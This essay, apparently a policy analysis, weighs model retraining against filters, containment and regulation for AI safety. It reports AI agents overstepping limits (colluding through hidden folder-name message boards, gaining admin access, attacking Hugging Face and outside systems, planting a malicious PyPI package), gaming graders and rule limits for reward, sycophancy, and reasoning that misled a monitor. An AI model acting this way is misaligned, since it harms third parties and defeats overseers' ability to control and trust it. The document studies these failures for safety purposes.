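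The think tank wanted developers to require filters and switch them on by default, give users a direct way to report problems, publish figures on violations and write clearer instructions for businesses. Developers could put most of this into their contracts without a new law or a retrained model. Enforcing it is harder, because a developer has to inspect how thousands of customers have set up their products. A trained refusal has the advantage of coming with the model into every app, including those whose owners never switched on a filter.

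## Which failures require a change to the model itself?

Training can give a model faults as well as refusals, and both are present in every app that uses the model. A system prompt may tell the model to be blunt or stay within a budget, but the weights determine how it responds.

Fixing a fault that came from training doesn't always require more training, because better instructions, a filter or tighter permissions might prevent the harm. Experiments that change only the instructions or only the training give the most useful evidence on whether the model itself has to change.

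### The flattering model

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions.

The flattery came at least partly from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that score highly. OpenAI combines several scores, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

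OpenAI's own rules already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI did not test for flattery before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction.

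The system prompt seems to have contributed too. Willison (2025) published a comparison of leaked prompts from before and after OpenAI's first fix. The earlier prompt told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, said the original instructions had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote".

OpenAI began withdrawing the model version the day after it changed the prompt. Its account gives no figure for how much flattery remained in between, so outsiders can't tell how well the new prompt would have worked alone. A proper test would run the old and new models with both the old and new prompts. If the new model still flattered people more than the old one with the new prompt, the weights would be partly responsible. OpenAI withdrew the model even though it already had an easier fix, which suggests that it didn't trust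 the prompt to be enough. This is weak evidence, though, because a company facing public complaints might have withdrawn the model anyway.

Restoring old weights works only when an earlier version lacks the fault, and it discards any improvements from the update. For a lasting fix, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change both its training methods and its system prompts.

### Retraining for conversations about distress

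To improve ChatGPT's responses to users in acute distress, OpenAI trained a new version of the model instead of going back to an old one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped write ideal answers, rate the models' answers and advise on the approach. The company turned its aims into detailed guides to good and bad answers, which it used to train the model and measure its progress.

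In one published example, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The retrained model acknowledges the user's fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

| Kind of conversation | Acceptable answers in difficult tests, August → October version | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory answers in real use | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
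|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | About 80% | 42% |

The difficult tests are the best evidence that the new weights made a difference, because they compare two versions of the same model. But OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and an automated system graded the answers against the company's own guides. The scores therefore show that OpenAI repaired known weaknesses, but they may be weaker evidence of how the model handles situations the company hadn't thought of.

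The clinicians found smaller improvements, though they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements, so a competent psychiatrist might reject some of the answers that OpenAI counts as good. Retraining may not explain all of the improvement in real use, because around the same time OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added break reminders and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. None of the figures measures whether users came to less harm.

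Retraining can also have side effects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October version scored better in 12 of 13 categories of disallowed content and slightly worse on extremism. On a test of short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, but a developer that retrains a model to be kinder still has to retest its factual accuracy.

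The published results don't include the August model with the clinicians' guidance in its system prompt, so they show that retraining worked but not that it was necessary. The model still seems to matter, because a filter can recognise a suicidal message and display a phone number, but something has to write the next reply if the conversation continues. Sending the conversation to a safer model works only if somebody has already trained one.

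### The same instructions with different training

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by keeping the instructions the same and varying the training. Shen started with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and had it work as an agent on simulated tasks. In one kind of task, the agent had to complete computing jobs and was allowed to send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the software let the agent exceed it, which could get more work done. The agent could always finish the task within the rules, but it could always score higher by breaking them.

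Shen trained one version of the model on the value of its work alone. Another version received the same reward minus a penalty if it broke a rule at any point:

reward = value of the work − λ × (1 if the agent broke a rule, 0 if it didn't)

Here λ, the size of the penalty, was 1. Obeying is the better strategy only if the penalty is larger than the most an agent can gain by cheating. Suppose an honest agent can earn at most 0.7 and a cheating one 1.0. Cheating still earns more after a penalty of 0.2, at 0.8, but earns nothing after a penalty of 1.

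With a tight limit on requests, the untrained model finished the job without breaking a rule in 72.9% of attempts. Training on work alone reduced this to 25.0%, and training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%. But the model trained on work alone got more done, partly by making requests it had no permission to make, so a developer who measured only output would have seen an improvement.

When Shen raised the limit, the model trained with the penalty used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts, so it hadn't simply become overcautious.

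Shen then gave the models tasks unlike those in their training. In these new tasks, the rules changed partway through. For example, an owner might revise a checking rule after the agent had obtained a passing report, so the agent needed a new one before it could publish. The table shows how many of 48 attempts each model completed without breaking a rule.

| Setting | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with a penalty |
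|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse operations | 37 | 25 | 42 |
| Financial settlement | 27 | 16 | 40 |
| Manufacturing quality | 28 | 17 | 40 |
| Public services | 13 | 16 | 22 |

Training on work alone made the model less safe in three of the four settings, so retraining does not guarantee improvement. The penalty helped in all four, but in the public services setting more than half the attempts still broke a rule. The settings share the same 24 tasks in different wording, so they are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

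In one experiment, a model learned to break rules even though only a quarter of its training tasks rewarded doing so. After 128 rounds of training, it profited from breaking the rules in 97.9% of test attempts. Rule-breaking was also hard to undo once learned. When Shen added the penalty only after a period of training on work alone, the model still broke the limit on requests in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for a model that continued without the penalty. In a similar test, a model trained with the penalty from the start broke the limit in only 4 of 48 attempts.

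The experiment has an important limitation as evidence for retraining, because Shen deliberately left the rules unenforced. A company could stop an agent from exceeding a request limit without retraining it, by having the service reject the extra requests. The same is true of any rule that software can check before an action takes effect. Training is more useful where no such check exists, and the penalty's benefits did carry over to tasks with unfamiliar rules. Nobody has tested whether they would carry over as well in much larger models.

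### Break-ins by agents under test

Several incidents in 2026 involved both faulty containment and misaligned behaviour. The largest was the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs what OpenAI's agents did.

The agents' task was to break into target programs, each through one specified weakness, but an estimated 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into that way. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could leave messages in folder names. The company had also switched off its cybersecurity filters to measure the agents' skill.

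The agents' conduct was a separate problem from these faults and choices in the set-up. Their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified weakness. About 1,200 agents nevertheless used the store as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. They were looking for information about an automated grader so that they could disguise their cheating, but OpenAI wasn't running the check they were trying to fool.

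OpenAI had already tried fixing only the set-up. In late June, agents had gained administrator control of the store and were leaving each other messages there. After heavy use caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the weakness that had given the agents control, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up new message boards, and within about a week they had administrator access again.

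Complete isolation would probably have protected Hugging Face, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, but the July restart shows how hard that is to achieve when thousands of agents are looking for a gap. Fixing only the agents' conduct would also have prevented the attack, because an agent that reported that its task was impossible and stopped would have done no damage, even with unrestricted access to the store.

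METR's account leaves some doubt about how to describe the conduct. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

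Anthropic's incidents allow a closer comparison because the company reran parts of them with different evidence and different models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

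Anthropic had earlier described the incidents as closer to operational failures. TechSpot quotes the company as blaming a "failure of operational security" while admitting that its models were not "perfectly aligned". The September assessment put more emphasis on the models' conduct, which varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.
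- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company. It assumed that the attack was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In most reruns, however, it carried on.

To find out what would have changed the models' behaviour, Anthropic restarted them partway through the incidents and edited the information they could see. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions might therefore have greatly reduced the problem in Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 needed more than that.

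| Change | Likely effect on Anthropic's incidents | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the tests from the internet | Prevents all four break-ins | The same conduct when a model does have access |
| Give the model clearer information | Opus 4.7 attacks much less often | Mythos 5 continues unless the evidence is unambiguous |
| Switch on the cybersecurity filters | Blocks the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth | The filters would also block the test itself |
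| Retrain the model | Makes harmful actions less frequent | Some models still take them in simulations |

Isolation would have been the quickest and surest remedy for these four cases, but it doesn't work when a model is meant to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Most agents that people use for real work will also be given such access deliberately.

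### What different training changed

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight models through them. In one scenario, the model had to retrieve data that it could get only by going outside the permitted systems. In another, it had ordinary technical work that it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system.

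| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models rarely or never tried to leave the sandbox, which is a large improvement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 at avoiding harmful actions, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the models' exact ranking, partly because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

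These models differ in many ways besides their safety training. In a narrower comparison, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of exercises in good conduct. In one type, the task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The comparison measured biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with the task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score fell from about 5.2 at the midpoint to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

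Anthropic made one version of Mythos 5 with early training exercises of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them because its staff found it much more usable and the safety tests showed only a slight difference. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It passed over the better-behaved version partly because its tests couldn't detect how much the difference mattered.

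Training can also create the problem. Anthropic deliberately taught a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat at its training tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This is good evidence that what a developer rewards in training can determine whether an agent attacks, even when every model has the same opportunity.

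But developers who retrain a model can only fix the problems they know about. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, and Anthropic's missed the recklessness of Mythos 5. Improving one kind of behavior also doesn't ensure that others improve. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the simulations above, but Anthropic reports that it exploited a weakness in a sandbox during an outside partner's test and read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. It also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because the model more often followed system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false.

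### The case for containment

Some security specialists think the break-ins mainly show the importance of containment. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, argues that long-established security practices still determine how such incidents end, and that the same lessons can be drawn from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. On this view, imperfect training is the reason to invest in containment. Containment works even against faults that no one has tested for, whereas a developer can train away only the faults it has found.

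This is a strong reply, and Anthropic largely accepts it. The company believes its incidents wouldn't have happened in properly isolated environments. It has since added monitors that can halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. A developer that relied on retraining alone would have to accept harmful-action rates like those of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, or hope that the real rates are lower than the simulated ones.

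But the quality of monitoring can depend on how the monitored model behaves. Anthropic ran an existing monitor over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning described everything as simulated, which misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50% of them. Anthropic could fix this without retraining Mythos 5, but only after discovering that the model's explanations were unreliable.

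The filter in Claude Code's auto mode, which never receives the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects it would have missed most of the research model's actions because the attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow.

Containment also becomes less useful as an agent's job requires more access. During training, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and found no payment card of its own, so it used a colleague's, reasoning that this was acceptable in a sandbox. A company can't cut a purchasing agent off from every card and website, but it can limit the loss by capping the agent's spending and requiring approval for large purchases. Below the cap, whether the agent uses the right card depends mostly on how its developer trained it.

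## Which risks lie outside the reach of any one product or company?

A developer can isolate its tests, cap its agents' spending and train its next model more carefully. These steps affect only models it controls and harm it can trace to a particular use. Other risks come from copies of its models running elsewhere, other developers' choices, or the combined effect of millions of individually harmless uses.

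### Open-weight models

People can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall copies they have already downloaded. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

Users can also undo an open-weight model's safety training. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", a method meant to make models resist harmful modification. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

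The danger from text models depends on how capable they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has not closed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026.

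Attackers may have to wait longer for open-weight models to gain some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had about half a year earlier. That comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Many people who use open models don't run them themselves. The largest models are far too big for a home computer, so users often rent access from a hosting company, which can add filters and close accounts. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Safeguards applied by hosts could therefore cover a good deal of ordinary use, but an attacker who can afford the hardware can avoid every host. Bengio and colleagues see more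 promise against such an attacker in removing harmful material from the training data, which a developer has to do before training the model.

### Stolen weights

Weights are stored in files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The company may not notice. The thief can then remove the safeguards, just as users of an open-weight model can.

Stealing the model weights would also bypass the vetting of users. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same weights, so a thief would immediately have the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations. Defenders would not get the months they have to prepare before open-weight models match those capabilities.

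In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum, though the company had shared them only with approved researchers. The leak is evidence that access rules can fail, but not of how much damage a theft would do now, because LLaMA was far weaker than today's models.

Companies can reply that protecting weights requires neither a new law nor retraining. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports one such effort. That total doesn't show how many weaknesses remain or whether any of them exposed the weights. A careful developer also can't secure its rivals' computers, and in a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, protecting weights was the voluntary commitment companies kept least.

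### Use inside a developer

Before a model is released, its developer's staff use it for testing, research and writing code. Warnings and age limits in the public product have no effect at this stage. Staff may also switch off filters, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Few outsiders know how capable the model is. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

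Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models to find security flaws, shows how much a company can do in private. When Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026, it said it had already found thousands of serious flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Attackers can use a flaw to break in until someone repairs it. Anthropic began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, but a dishonest employee or a less scrupulous developer could have sold them, and the software's users would have had no warning.

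A company can make its private work easier to check. Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing the description would produce a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches the earlier hash.

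This is a clever way to be open about dangerous information, but it covers only what the company enters. Anthropic (2026) lists 7,349 hashes on its disclosure dashboard, out of 37,966 possible flaws its models have found. Outside investigators could examine more, as METR did at OpenAI, but only if the company lets them in. METR's investigation also came after the break-in.

### Developers who do not take part

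Policy-level measures affect only the companies that adopt them. None of the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues listed as having safety frameworks in November 2025 was Chinese, so the list left out Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the makers of Kimi and GLM. Some developers may have adopted frameworks since. Having a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its weights private. Amazon, for example, was on the list and later released the weights of Ergo.

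If safeguards make one product irritating, its users can move to another. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Price is an obvious reason to switch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. These figures don't show that anyone switched to escape a safeguard.

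A careful company can fairly say it still protects its own customers, most of whom aren't looking for a riskier product. Suppose a measure halves accidental harm among the 80% of users it covers, and all users would otherwise face equal risks. Total accidental harm falls by 40%. If one in ten of the covered users moves to a service without the measure, it still falls by 36%.

The same calculation doesn't work for misuse. If even one model that is good enough for the purpose is unprotected, every attacker can move to it, and total harm may hardly fall. Companies that refuse to take part are therefore a much bigger obstacle to preventing weapons development than to preventing accidental harm.

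### Harm from many harmless uses

If thousands of firms use chatbots for tasks like reconciling invoices and each then hires one fewer trainee, young people may struggle to start a career in accounting. This can happen without any single request doing harm or any firm breaking a rule. A filter can't prevent it, because the request looks the same whether or not it replaces a trainee, and a developer that refused such work would lose it to a rival.

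There is little evidence about how many jobs will eventually be lost to AI. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they couldn't yet automate its jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Epoch AI is a small employer with unusual work. Employers can also cut posts before AI can do a whole job, by giving the remaining staff more to do.

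Software maintenance is a better-documented example of how individually harmless uses of AI can add up to a problem. One report of a security flaw can help the volunteers who maintain a free program, but thousands can overwhelm them. Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a wave of submissions, many of them from researchers using AI tools.

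Power can become concentrated in a similar way. Anthropic has good reason to vet the organisations that use its strongest models to find flaws, but if every leading developer does this, a few companies will decide who gets to defend themselves first. Open-weight models are the best answer to this problem because people can use them without asking a developer for permission. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own Māori speech models, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. But developers can't withhold open-weight models from attackers either, so reducing one risk increases the other. It would mostly fall to governments to support people who lose their jobs, which takes public money and usually legislation.

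### Can society strengthen its defences instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to attack than restrict models. This approach has an advantage over safeguards inside products because fixing a flaw in a computer system helps protect it whichever model an attacker uses. Software security is a good test of the approach because attackers and defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, and several organisations publish counts of them.

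Researchers record known flaws in a public catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reports a total above 100,000. Another count reached 97,664 on the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching.

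Newly recorded vulnerabilities can include old flaws as well as new ones, so the rise doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains that part of the increase comes from some organisations adding old records.

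According to VulnCheck, attackers have exploited about 1.4% of flaws, or 1,363 flaws in 2026, and this share has stayed stable. That is some reassurance that AI isn't turning every discovery into an attack. In July, a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

But a stable share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws. The share is also a poor measure of risk. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total without a change in attacks. Recent flaws may still be exploited later, and some attacks go undetected. The share does not measure damage either, since one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations.

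Other figures also suggest that attackers are gaining. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In VulnCheck's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

One likely reason is that a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the new one, see what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google's researchers think AI may be making this comparison easier. Defenders therefore have to install repairs quickly as well as write them.

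### Finding flaws and fixing them

Glasswing's public records track flaws from discovery to repair, but only in open-source software. The table compares Anthropic's counts from May with those from November. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the May counts to a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
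| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Still unrepaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had repaired a larger share by November, but the backlog had roughly tripled. Anthropic adds that a published repair may not be widely installed.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic, with 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the flaws with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic's 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, even if they never answered the report. Anthropic's count is the better measure of repairs, but even by that count about seven in eight reported flaws remain open.

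VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, considers the results a failure. It points out that only 15 more flaws were marked as fixed between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new findings. It also treats a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. The argument about duplicates seems mistaken, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

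The size of the backlog may also exaggerate the danger. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic weren't vulnerabilities and that six were low severity. They had yet to assess the other nine. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The public records also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners, such as Microsoft and Cisco, find and fix in their own products.

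The records show a shortage of people to check and repair the flaws that AI models find. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Organisations with enough staff for the work have done much better. APNIC describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used AI to find and resolve hundreds of issues in one release cycle. KIberblick, which runs a small search, checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have acted on 80% of its 120 reports.

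A rough comparison of these figures suggests that defenders' head start of a few months is too short for open-source projects to catch up on repairs at their present pace. On Barry's measure, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. By 2 November, Glasswing had been running for almost seven months, and maintainers had repaired about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. Open-weight models may not yet be able to find the unrepaired flaws, since a similar average score doesn't mean that a model can repeat particular discoveries.

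Software is also an easier case than most. Once someone has written a fix, copying it costs almost nothing, whereas defending against a new disease may require developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine. Slow progress in software is therefore a bad sign for fields where every step takes longer.

More staff and better tools would help, and companies can pay for both without a new law. Getting everyone to install security patches is harder. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether anyone had already broken in. The order doesn't bind private hospitals, local schools or companies, many of which run the same software.

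## Do companies keep safety rules that no law enforces?

US federal agencies have to follow CISA's order, but most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. A company decides whether to add a filter, isolate a test or hire an outside auditor, and it can change its mind later. Its choice depends largely on what the safeguard costs and what its rivals do.

### What a safeguard costs the company

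The most obvious drawback of voluntary safety rules is that they slow companies down. Anthropic reports that businesses using Claude Code's auto mode submit more code changes, so a company that insisted on approval prompts would probably sell a slower product. Safety testing also delays releases. As Thomas (2026) describes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, the more careful company releases its models later, loses customers and may then lose the investors who pay for the next model's computing power.

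Safeguards can also make a product seem less capable. A chatbot that expresses uncertainty looks weaker than a rival that always sounds certain. Sometimes safeguards do make a product less capable, as when Claude Fable 5.1's filters interfered with harmless tasks.

An effective safeguard may reduce the income of a company that earns money from attention. In the trial of warning labels by Ibrahim and colleagues, the stronger warnings made people slightly less willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them. That is good for safety, but in data on return visits it looks the same as the effect of a design mistake. The company also sees the lost visits within days but has no record of any injuries the warnings prevent.

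Keeping records creates a legal risk. A log of everything an agent did helps engineers find the cause of an accident, but the victim's lawyers can use it too. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper had seen company emails, which a plaintiff would also want to see. A company that investigates its own products thoroughly can therefore produce evidence against itself, although a court may also blame a company that never investigated.

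Such drawbacks can decide whether a company uses a safety measure. Anthropic, for example, released the more usable version of Mythos 5 instead of the better-behaved one. That was a choice about training, but a filter that made the model equally awkward to use would have met the same objection.

Some safeguards benefit the companies that adopt them. Auto mode interrupts people less and, in Anthropic's trial, blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, so the company needed no law to adopt it. Companies have less reason to keep safeguards that customers would rather do without or that mostly benefit other people.

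### Why two companies might both leave a safeguard out

Suppose two companies sell similar AI agents, and each must decide whether to adopt a safeguard that slows its agent down. The table shows their profits, using invented numbers.

| | Company B adopts | Company B doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Company A adopts | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| Company A doesn't adopt | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

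Two competing companies both do better if they both adopt safety rules than if neither does, because fewer accidents make customers more willing to use AI agents. But a company that adopts the rules alone loses its impatient customers to its rival.

If B adopts the safeguard, A gets 8 by adopting it and 10 by leaving it out. If B doesn't adopt it, A gets 3 by adopting it and 5 by leaving it out. Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by leaving the safeguard out, and the same is true for B. Both therefore leave it out and get 5 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both companies sincerely want agents to be safer.

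Now suppose that a company without the safeguard expects to pay a penalty, *p*. Leaving it out brings 10 − *p* if the rival adopts and 5 − *p* if the rival doesn't, so adopting is better in both cases when

8 > 10 − *p* and 3 > 5 − *p*.

Both conditions hold when *p*, the expected penalty, is above 2. The expected penalty is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount, so if only one violation in ten leads to a penalty, the amount has to exceed 20, which is twice the most a company can earn in this game.

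The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces an expected penalty of 3, A adopts the safeguard and B doesn't, so A gets 3 and B gets 10. A is then worse off than when neither company had the safeguard. In 2024, Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* warned of a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences, and called for enforceable safety standards that apply to everyone.

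Companies in this position should want a rule that also binds their rivals, and several leading AI developers do ask for one. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the published positions of five developers. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block the release of a dangerous model, and Microsoft has proposed licences. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. Developers that ask for binding rules may fear being undercut, but large companies may also want them because they can afford to comply with rules that would burden a small competitor. Some competitors have objected to the proposals.

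The game so far assumes that the companies choose only once. Real companies meet year after year, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each keeps the safeguard for as long as the other does, and let δ be the value a company places on next year's profit compared with this year's, from 0 to 1. Keeping the safeguard brings 8 every year. Dropping it brings 10 in the first year and 5 in every later year, once the rival has dropped it too. Keeping it is at least as profitable when

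8 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. A company that values next year's profit at 40% or more of this year's would therefore keep its word without any law.

But this assumes that the rival notices the breach within a year. If a company can hide it for a second year, it collects 10 twice, and δ has to be at least √0.4, or about 0.63. Outside audits can therefore help even without penalties, because they shorten the time a breach stays hidden. Cooperation is also fragile if a company believes that whoever builds the best model soonest will win the whole market, because it then has little reason to care about later rounds.

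### Pressure from outside the law

Bad publicity can be enough of a penalty in the game, even without a court. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days of public complaints. Reputational pressure works best when customers can see the fault. Users notice when a chatbot praises every idea they have, but hardly any can tell how well the company guards its model weights.

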